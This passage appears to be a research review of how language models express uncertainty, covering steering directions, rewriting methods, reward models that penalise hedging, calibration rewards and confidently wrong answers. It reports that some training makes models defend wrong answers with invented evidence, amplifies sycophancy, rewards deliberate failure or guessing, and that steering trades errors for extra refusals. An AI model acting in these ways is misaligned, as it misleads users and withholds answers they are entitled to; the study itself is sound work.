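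Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to those from faithful uncertainty tuning, with win rates of 95% to 98% for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. The judges compared the quality of the wording, so these results don't show whether the new wording helped them spot wrong answers.

### Rewriting with phrases of known strength

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and edits its finished answer. It describes confidence as a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1, because readers interpret the same phrase differently. The version that worked best draws 20 replies and groups them by meaning. If 14 share the most common meaning, the curve is a beta distribution with parameters 14 and 6, whose mean is 0.7.

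The system then corrects the mean μ using a formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong:

$$\ln\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'} = w\,\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+b$$

If the fit gives *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.85, a mean of 0.7 becomes 0.5. The system then searches a prepared list of hedging phrases, each with its own curve. It shortlists the 30 phrases whose means are closest to 0.5, picks the five whose curves match best, and has a language model rewrite the answer using them.

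Across five open models, the ECE of the confidence expressed in the answers fell by an average of 45% to 59%, depending on the benchmark. Using token probabilities as the source of confidence worked somewhat less well, reducing ECE by 42% to 51%. Corrections fitted on one benchmark also helped on the others. When the rewriting model was given the curve without suggested phrases, it preserved the content equally well, but its wording followed the curve less closely.

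Part of the drop in ECE may come from making every answer sound less sure, which wouldn't help anyone pick out the wrong ones. The readers were three small language models that had also rated the phrases in the list. Yeh and colleagues checked the models' ratings against human ones, but the overlap may still make the method look better than it is, as a similar overlap may have done for LACIE. The correction also aims at accuracy, so it doesn't target faithful uncertainty as defined earlier. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean how little a reader's beliefs would have to change on learning the truth.

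### Steering: finding a direction for uncertainty

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as a point in space, and moving the point in a particular direction can change what the model writes. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a direction that controls how uncertain the wording sounds.

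They asked three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trivia questions, with an instruction to hedge when unsure. Llama 3.1 70B rated how uncertain the answers sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then took the questions with the most and least uncertain answers, and recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the answer began. The direction for a given layer is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1:

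$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{unsure}}-\bar h_{\text{sure}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{unsure}}-\bar h_{\text{sure}}\rVert}$$

With only two numbers per token, the averages might be (4, 1) for unsure answers and (1, 5) for sure ones. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, −0.8). To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of this direction to the activations of every token as it writes:

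$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha r$$

At a strength α of 2, a token at (1, 5) moves to (2.2, 3.4), closer to the average for unsure answers. The researchers apply this shift in the middle and later layers, using a separate direction for each layer.

Steering with positive strengths made the wording of all three models more uncertain, and negative strengths made it less uncertain, though Qwen2.5 responded less than the others. A direction found on one question set also worked on two others. Since judge models had both selected the examples and measured the effect, Ji and colleagues repeated the extraction without a judge, by comparing answers with stock phrases such as "I simply don't know". Steering Llama with the new direction had a similar effect.

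The direction, computed as the difference between the averages, may reflect missing knowledge as well as a hedging style, because the model often doesn't know the answers to questions that draw uncertain responses.

### Setting the strength of steering

Steering every answer equally would only make the model more timid. Ji and colleagues therefore set the strength by the gap between uncertainty over meaning and uncertainty in the wording:

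$$\alpha(x)=\min\bigl\{\alpha_{\max},\ \max\bigl[0,\ u_{\text{meaning}}(x)-u_{\text{words}}(x)\bigr]\bigr\}$$

The first uncertainty is the entropy of the meaning clusters in ten sampled answers, divided by its maximum, ln 10. Suppose six answers to the sotorasib question name G12C and four name G12D. The entropy is then 0.67 and the uncertainty 0.29. If the wording has an uncertainty of 0.05, the gap is 0.24. If all ten answers differed in meaning, the gap would be 0.95.

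This scale gives little weight to doubt between two answers. Even a five-to-five split produces an uncertainty of only 0.30, although the model is as likely to give one answer as the other. The formula also never produces a negative strength, so it can add hedges but can't remove unnecessary ones.

The system steers only the answers that a detector flags as likely to be wrong. The detector uses the uncertainty of both the meaning and the wording, and usually did slightly better than one based on meaning alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, adding the uncertainty of the wording raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.76.

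### Fewer confident errors, more refusals

Across four models, steering cut confident errors by about 30% on average. The table shows percentages of all questions before and after steering, averaged over three question sets. The researchers treated every error before steering as confident because hedged errors were rare.

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Refusals | Right answers |
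|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to express degrees of doubt instead of abstaining. But for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two thirds of the drop in confident errors came from giving fewer wrong answers, mostly by refusing to answer, and the rest came from hedging wrong answers. For Qwen, hedging accounted for more than half of the drop.

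Refusals reduced Mistral's wrong answers by 11.5 per 100 questions and its right answers by only 1.9. In some of the lost right answers, the extra details varied between samples, which raised the measured uncertainty even though the main answer stayed the same.

The correlation between wording and uncertainty about meaning also rose, from 0.28 to 0.60 for Mistral but only from 0.32 to 0.39 for Qwen.

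A control experiment suggests that the choice of direction explains only part of the drop in confident errors, and that disturbing the activations at random is sometimes enough to change a shaky answer. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations in random directions at the same strength reduced confident errors on PopQA from 33.7% to 28.8%, while the real direction reduced them to 21.6%. On TriviaQA, random directions reduced them from 23.3% to 20.1%, about three quarters of the effect of the real direction, which reduced them to 19.0%.

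Sampling ten answers to every question is slow, so the researchers also trained probes, small linear models that predict both uncertainties from the activations at the end of the question. With probes, confident errors fell only to 29.7% on PopQA and 22.3% on TriviaQA. On a third dataset, the probes kept most of the benefit. All the tests used short factual answers. Steering acts on the whole answer, so it would be poorly suited to hedging one doubtful date in a paragraph.

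### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for smaller components behind the same behaviour in Qwen3-4B. They used short logic stories in which a pencil is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the model should name the third with certainty. If it rules out only one, the model should, depending on the instructions, write that the pencil "might" be in a given box, decline to answer, or report low confidence.

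The model was too sure in 14% of the uncertain stories when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline, and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The researchers then used transcoders, tools that break a layer's computation into many separate features. They looked for features that were more active in uncertain stories and also made words such as "might" more likely.

Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on answers that expressed certainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model sounds certain by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default. If the override is too weak, the answer sounds certain.

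Strengthening these features corrected 32 of 34 answers whose wording was overconfident and changed 30 of 82 unwarranted answers to "I don't know", but it corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical scores. A method that corrects a model's verbal hedging may therefore leave its numerical confidence scores as inflated as before.

The intervention changed tone as well as hedges. When asked whether someone could chop a carrot with a sword, the model originally said it was "certainly possible". After the intervention, it called this "an unusual and impractical scenario". This is some of the clearest evidence that changing a model's internals can affect implicit cues such as tone, though it comes from a few examples and the content of the answers changed too.

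Mazzaccara and colleagues see their results as support for the direction that Ji and colleagues found. The link is indirect because the two papers study different kinds of uncertainty. The uncertainty in the pencil stories comes from the text the model is given, while in trivia it comes from gaps in what the model learned. Mazzaccara and colleagues also tested only one small model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

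### Does internal confidence drive behaviour?

The case for all these methods would be stronger if models already used their internal confidence to decide what to do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests this for abstention but not for wording.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Its token probabilities, calibrated on other questions, served as the measure of its confidence. It then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which it chose on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. When that confidence was 77%, GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain.

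To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which its best answer had a large lead over abstaining, did the same for 25 on which the lead was small, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of new questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

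Accuracy among the questions Gemma answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% over that range. The extra answers must therefore have been right about 51% of the time, nearly as often as those Gemma gave when steered towards low confidence. Confidence strongly influenced whether Gemma answered, but it only weakly predicted which answers were likely to be right.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to shifted confidence and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence. This split is less convincing than the overall effect, because their measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. The measure partly contains the behaviour it is meant to explain. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem, because they measured confidence before offering the option to abstain,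 but it shows only a correlation.

Abstention also depends on the model and the prompt. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. When they told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated level, the instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one.

This experiment comes close to the causal test of wording that Yona and colleagues called for. The missing step is to apply a confidence direction like Gemma's to ordinary written answers. If the amount of hedging then changed with the steering, as abstention did, that would be good evidence that wording can depend directly on internal confidence.

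### Cost, access and changes to the text

| Method | Needs the model's weights | Preparation | Work for each answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | Write a system prompt | One reply | Hedges |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | Yes | Sample and hedge answers, then fine-tune | One reply | Hedges from a fixed scale |
| Metacognitive feedback | Yes | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | One reply and one rewrite | Hedges suited to the reader |
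| Retrieval-augmented rewriting | No | Build a phrase list and mark some answers | 20 replies, grouping and one rewrite | Hedges |
| Steering | Yes | Find the direction | Ten samples or a probe, then a steered reply | Hedges, refusals and some tone |

Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface is limited to prompting it and rewriting its answers. Prompting needs almost no extra computation but has the smallest and least reliable effect. Rewriting gives more control, but generating 20 replies to each question would be hard to justify for a chatbot with many users.

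Developers with access to the weights can save computation in the long run by fine-tuning the model once. For faithful uncertainty tuning, generating the data took 15 hours and training took about 2.5 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip. After that, the model hedges without any extra samples. Metacognitive feedback needs more training, but a developer can change the style of the hedges later without repeating it. Steering needs no training of the model itself, though the version that worked best needs repeated samples for every question.

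None of these methods deliberately adjusts length or detail. Rewriting is supposed to preserve the content, so a low-confidence answer about sotorasib would still name G12D, with "possibly" in front. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, detail made hedged answers more persuasive, so leaving it in may weaken the hedge.

A developer could use the sentence scores from metacognitive feedback to have the rewriting model broaden or drop low-scoring details, as well as hedge them, without retraining the original model. A study could test whether this improves on hedging alone by showing people the same answers with doubtful details hedged, with them broadened or dropped, and with both kinds of change, then comparing how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

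## Why preference training favours confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues suggested that preference training helps make models sound sure by default, because people who compare answers tend to pick the more convincing one. Tests of reward models, which stand in for human judges during this training, support the idea. Nearly all of this evidence concerns explicit hedges, with a little on length and supporting detail.

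### How a slight dislike becomes a habit

Preference training usually has three steps. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Finally, the language model learns to write answers that score highly.

For each pair, the reward model minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(q,y_c)-R(q,y_r)\bigr)$$

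where *R* is the score, *q* is the question, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. As before, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference in score is therefore a forecast of people's choices. If one answer scores a point more than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 2 points for naming the right target of the drug sotorasib and subtracts 3 for hedging (the numbers are invented).

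| Reply | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It's G12C. | Yes | 2 |
| It's G12D. | No | 0 |
| I'm not sure, but I think it's G12C. | Yes | −1 |
| I'm not sure, but I think it's G12D. | No | −3 |

This reward model scores a plain wrong answer one point higher than a hedged right one, even though it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The language model can control only the wording of its answer, not whether it is right. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, a plain reply scores 2*p* on average and a hedged one scores 2*p* − 3. The plain reply scores higher at every level of confidence, so the language model has no incentive to hedge, even when it is guessing.

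A much smaller penalty can have nearly the same effect. Suppose annotators choose the plain version in 55 of 100 comparisons between answers that are otherwise equally good. The reward model learns a gap of ln(55/45), or 0.20 points. The last step of training usually maximises the score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of a plain answer against a hedged one are

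$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the model originally hedged half of its doubtful answers, it would hedge 12% of them at the training optimum with a β of 0.1, and 2% with a β of 0.05. Training may stop before it reaches this optimum, but it would still reduce hedging.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows formally that when people's comparisons favour agreement with the user on average, the reward can come to favour it too, and training then amplifies that preference. Answer length is a closer parallel to wording. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which training greatly amplified a slight preference in the data for longer answers.

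Annotators who can't check the facts may be reasonable to mark down hedged answers, because people often hedge when they know less, which makes hedged answers more likely to be wrong. But a model trained on those choices can learn to remove the hedge without improving the answer, and then the lack of a hedge is no longer a sign of greater knowledge.

### Annotators penalise doubt but don't favour added certainty

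In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant favoured confident wording. They paired questions about capital cities with 30 common ways of opening an answer. On average, plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03, openings that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored −1.86.

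They then examined the comparisons used to train this reward model. Weakened phrases appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengthened phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The annotators therefore penalised doubt without favouring added certainty, so the answers most likely to please them were those that didn't comment on confidence.

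Plain statements sound confident to readers. When 25 people saw only the opening of an answer, they chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with added expressions of certainty. A model that only drops its hedges will therefore convey high confidence without adding such expressions.

The reward model's bias looks far stronger than the annotators'. It scored plain statements 5.89 points higher than weakened ones, which would mean that people prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues describe the scored responses as opening phrases, not complete answers, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary text.

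They also compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained only to follow instructions used more phrases expressing uncertainty than certainty, while the version with preference training used more expressing certainty. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal. These comparisons provide part of the before-and-after test that the Irvine experiments lacked, but they don't test whether committing to an answer first makes the explanation more one-sided.

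In the annotation data, hedged and plain texts also differed in content. If the hedged texts were worse on average, annotators could have rejected them for their errors rather than their wording. A cleaner test keeps the answer the same and changes only the stated confidence.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on reward models of the time in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each answer in pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with the high score above the other, even for answers that people had rejected. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often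 than they did without scores.

Models trained on such rewards stated higher confidence than they did before preference training. Ordinary training also worsened their calibration and discrimination, though it generally improved accuracy. These results cover only confidence stated as a number, so they don't show how reward models judge tone.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. PPO-M changes the reward model. (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the training algorithm.) It takes a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, makes a copy of each with a high score *h* and a low score *l*, and minimises

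$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

The reward model learns to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The method needs no new labels because people have already chosen between the answers.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, finds the answer's reward $\hat r$, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

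$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and an answer earns 1.5, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 1.9, and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1. For an answer that earns 0.5, stating 90% lowers the reward to 0.1, and stating 10% raises it to 0.9.

Both corrections gave better calibration and discrimination than ordinary training, with similar or higher accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Scores on two tests of general conversation did not fall noticeably.

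However, neither correction directly rewards an honest probability. The PPO-C formula is linear in *s*, so the best stated confidence is always 0 or 1. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being half a point above average and a 40% chance of being half a point below, it maximises its expected reward by stating complete confidence. The proper scoring rules used for linguistic calibration avoid this problem. Both corrections also rely on preferences, not facts, so a wrong answer that people or the reward model rate highly would still get more reward when stated with high confidence.

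### The bias in newer reward models

The bias persists in reward models newer than those in the early tests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used, along with four models near the top of the current rankings, including the leader on RewardBench2.

The researchers wanted the models to rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. They used questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and added hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The honestly hedged answer in the sotorasib example can therefore lose in practice too.

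To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and found a direction *d* for hedging in the same way that Ji and colleagues found their steering direction. Instead of pushing activations along the direction, the correction removes what lies along it before the model computes a score:

$$h \leftarrow h-\alpha\,(d\cdot h)\,d$$

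At full strength (α = 1), the correction stops the score from depending on that direction. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and left average accuracy on RewardBench2 at 70.1%. After the correction, each model scored plain wording higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where it could not. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability, which the general penalty for hedging had masked.

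A similar correction for stated confidence was less reliable. The table shows the correlation between each reward model's preferred confidence level (low, medium or high) and whether it identified the right answer.

| Reward model | Original | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
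| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Applying the correction at full strength doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, probably because it removed useful information along with the bias. A developer would have to tune the strength for each reward model. Fein and colleagues did not train any language model on the corrected scores, so it is not yet known whether the correction would produce a chatbot that hedges in the right places.

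The direction of the bias on length, an implicit cue, now varies between models. The OpenAssistant model favoured wordy answers. Developers of several newer models had tried to remove this preference, and those models penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a longer right one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure to another. Removing only the penalty on hedging would leave persuasive detail as an implicit sign of confidence, and a model might still use it to win approval. The paper cites an experiment in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, which raised approval but barely changed how often they were right.

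The experiments don't support the broader claim in *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) that preference training rewards sounding sincere and leaves models indifferent to truth. The reward models preferred better answers when the wording was equal, and preference training generally raised accuracy in the tests by Leng and colleagues. But the reward models also penalise hedging, and the penalty can outweigh the reward for being right.

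### Guessing without preference training

Many models now also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, without using human preferences. This training can also encourage overconfidence. If a right answer gets 1 point and everything else gets 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance, and stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

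In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding only correctness with several rewards that also score stated confidence. They predicted that rewarding only correctness would fall at the overconfident end of the range, and their experiments broadly matched the predicted order.

Rewarding calibration alone can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right and its reward is minus the Brier score. If it gives its best answer and states 50% confidence, its average reward is −0.25, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. Adding a point for each right answer raises the average reward for the best answer to 0.25, which removes the incentive to fail on purpose.

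Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, tackled guessing directly by giving partial credit for "I don't know". With a credit of *c*, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *c*. Simply adding this credit to the usual training was unreliable, and could produce a model that always declined. They therefore trained on a different objective, which keeps up the pressure to solve problems when a model has started to decline too much:

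$$(1-c)\log P(\text{right})+c\log\bigl(1-P(\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the original model attempted every problem, the share of answers that were right rose from about 21% to about 67%. The cautious setting lost roughly 15% of the right answers, compared with 52% in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. The loss may be smaller in mathematics because a model's working often shows that it is stuck, while there is no such sign when it misremembers a date.

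These figures measure how often models guess, not their tone. A model that declines more often could still word its remaining answers just as confidently. Guessing and tone are connected, though. In one example, a model trained only on correctness wrote in its reasoning that a geometry problem was complicated, then guessed 1. A chatbot that hides the reasoning would show the user only the answer.

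### When hedging gets in the way

Annotators who dislike hedges have practical reasons. A decisive answer is quicker to read and act on, and a user who sees "I could be wrong" in every reply will soon skip over it. Training for caution can also make answers less informative, as LACIE training did, and lead models to withhold correct answers when they abstain.

Yona, Geva and Matias reply that a model can hedge only the date or line of code it is unsure about. The user then loses little time and knows what to check. This works only if the model has a separate confidence estimate for each claim and its training doesn't penalise even a single hedge.

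There is little direct evidence on whether hedges placed this way satisfy people. People usually preferred the answers written with the MetaFaith prompts, which suggests that they don't dislike all hedging. But they were comparing answers, not using them to get something done. Researchers don't seem to have followed users over weeks to see whether precise hedges make an assistant more or less pleasant to use.

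Zhou and colleagues tested usefulness over a longer exchange. They showed three groups of 25 people an imaginary AI's answers to 50 trivia questions, and told them after each question whether they had been right to rely on the AI. In the group where confident wording always marked right answers and hedges always marked wrong ones, people made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group, which saw five confident errors among the first 20 questions, made the right choice only 86% of the time on later questions, even though the wording on those was reliable. A third group saw five hedged right answers instead, and recovered to 98%.

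No real model can match its wording to the facts that perfectly, so the 97% is an upper limit. The difference between the other two groups matters more for preference training. Someone who compares two answers side by side sees the small inconvenience of a hedge, but not the lasting harm of a confident error. If annotators judged a whole series of answers after learning which were right, they might favour a different style.

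### OpenAI's published rules

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, included a detailed attempt to balance the two sides. The rule of thumb was to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does. The model was to hedge more clearly when doubt was greater or the stakes were higher, use ordinary phrases such as "I think", and avoid percentages unless someone asked for them.

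Under the rules, when a significant part of an answer was in doubt, the model could put a qualifier next to that part or at the end of the answer. It was supposed to omit doubtful details that weren't essential and round figures it was unsure of. For example, it could say that "over 100" large animal species died out in the last ice age, but not "127". The rules on omitting and rounding use specificity as an implicit cue, much like the methods that broaden doubtful answers.

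OpenAI also treated excessive hedging as a fault. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a fixed code computed from the word. This code appears in so many programming tutorials that a model can memorise it, so giving it correctly but adding "If I remember correctly" counted as a minor issue. For the less common word "gremlin", the model was supposed to say it wasn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong code was a violation even with a hedge, and a more serious violation without one.

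The overall ranking put a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Apart from "no answer", this is the order Fein and colleagues wanted from reward models, but none of the five models followed it.

A ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose a plain correct answer scores 4 points, a hedged correct answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a plain wrong answer 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, a plain answer scores 4*p* on average and a hedged one scores 1 + 2*p*. The plain answer is best above 50% and no answer is best below it, so hedging is never the best choice. If a plain wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, the plain answer averages 8*p* − 4, and hedging is best between 50% and 83%. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a developer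 who wants useful hedges has to decide how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one.

OpenAI has since updated the document, including on 29 October 2026. The announcement of that update, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a document organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and the update removes much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to an older one in philosophy and practice. The specific rules above are therefore best read as OpenAI's position in 2025.

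Published rules of this kind describe the behaviour a company wants, but the rewards used in training can teach a model to behave differently. If OpenAI's reward models penalised hedges as the five open ones did, training would make its models less likely to follow the rules. The company doesn't release its reward models, so outsiders can look for such a conflict only in the finished chatbot's answers.

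## When the internal confidence is itself wrong

Even if training never discouraged a model from hedging, its wording could be no more reliable than its internal confidence. When a model has high confidence in a false claim, a confidence-matched style makes the error sound sure. Readers who have learned to rely on that style will trust the error more than they would trust the same sentence from a chatbot that always sounds sure. The evidence on readers in this section mostly concerns explicit hedges. One experiment also tested more precise descriptions, which signal confidence implicitly but also give people something to check.

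### Better matching makes the remaining errors more convincing

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 75 are right. If all the answers sound alike, a reader who knows the model's record gives each one a 75% chance of being right. If the style matches the model's internal confidence, so that 60 answers sound assured and 40 are hedged, the reader learns how often each kind is right.

| Wording | Right | Wrong | Reader confidence |
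|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 75 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Matched, assured | 57 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Matched, hedged | 18 | 22 | 0.45 |

The reader is better off on average, since their mean confidence in the 25 wrong answers falls from 0.75 to 0.51. But their confidence in the three wrong answers that sound assured rises to 0.95. A reader who looks up every answer they are less than 0.9 confident in would have looked up all 100 before the style was matched, and caught every error. With the matched style, the same reader looks up 40, catches 22 errors and acts on the other three. Saving 60 searches may justify missing three errors, unless one of them could cause serious harm, as a wrong drug dose could.

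The three errors get their credit from the accuracy of the other assured answers. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{assured})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{assured})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{assured}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{assured}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Of the 100 answers, 75 are right, so the odds that an answer is right start at 3 to 1. Assured wording is 6.3 times as common among right answers (57 of 75) as among wrong ones (3 of 25), so it raises those odds to 19 to 1. If a better measure of confidence left only one assured error, the odds would be 57 to 1, and the reader would give that error a 98% chance of being right.

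The habit does more harm on subjects where the model's confidence is less reliable. Suppose only 75% of the assured answers on a subject are right, but the reader still gives each a probability of 0.95. The reader's Brier score is then 0.23, which is worse than the 0.19 they would get by ignoring the style and always giving 0.75. Relying on the assured wording would beat always giving 0.75 only if more than 85% of the assured answers were right, because 0.85 is the midpoint between the two forecasts.

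Some people treat confidence as a reason not to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users mock-ups of medical answers with confidence labels, percentages or phrases. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Interviewees found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, but said high confidence in a wrong one would put them off using the system again. In an experiment with 5,151 people, the same researchers found that indicators of confidence or sources had only a small effect on how people saw a chatbot, and none once people learned whether its answer was right. A confidence label therefore probably does little to make a single wrong answer more convincing, and most of the danger would come from habits people build up over time.

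Current models make many confident errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six labs to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In one set of tests, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a rating of at least 80, and only 15 had a rating below 50. A provisional re-marking lowered the share of wrong answers with high ratings from 72% to about 50%. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on legal cases. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) was wrong while rating its confidence at 9 or more out of 10 in 6.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. Both papers measured stated confidence, which can be too high even when better measures of internal confidence are low, but some errors score high on those measures too.

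### Errors made with high certainty

A model may be confidently wrong even about things it has learned correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions the model could answer. They kept the questions that a model got right in all six attempts, then asked them again after a short preamble, and the model got some of them wrong. In one version of the preamble, a child asks for help with a school project. In the second, which contains a few spelling mistakes, students named Alice and Bob prepare for a test.

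To see whether the models were unsure of these wrong answers, the researchers measured the probability of the first answer token, its margin over the next most likely token, and the entropy across clusters of answers with the same meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the certain side, depending on the model and measure. A style rule with the same threshold would give all of those errors confident wording.

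Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, made the problem worse. In the child setting, about 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral 7B had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. Using a larger model did not help either. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 made errors with as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more.

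These confident errors occurred on the same questions under both preambles more often than chance would predict. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error under either preamble had one under both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors.

The percentages describe errors on questions the model could answer, so they don't give the rate of confident errors in ordinary use. All the models were small by current standards, and the researchers chose preambles that produce errors. As a possible remedy, which the researchers didn't test, a system could measure agreement across several phrasings of a question instead of repeating the same one. Each model answered correctly when given the plain question, so the system should find conflicting answers and lower its confidence.

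### Errors that every sample repeats

Rephrasing may not help if the model has learned something false. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong answers that a model repeats with the same meaning in 15 fresh samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

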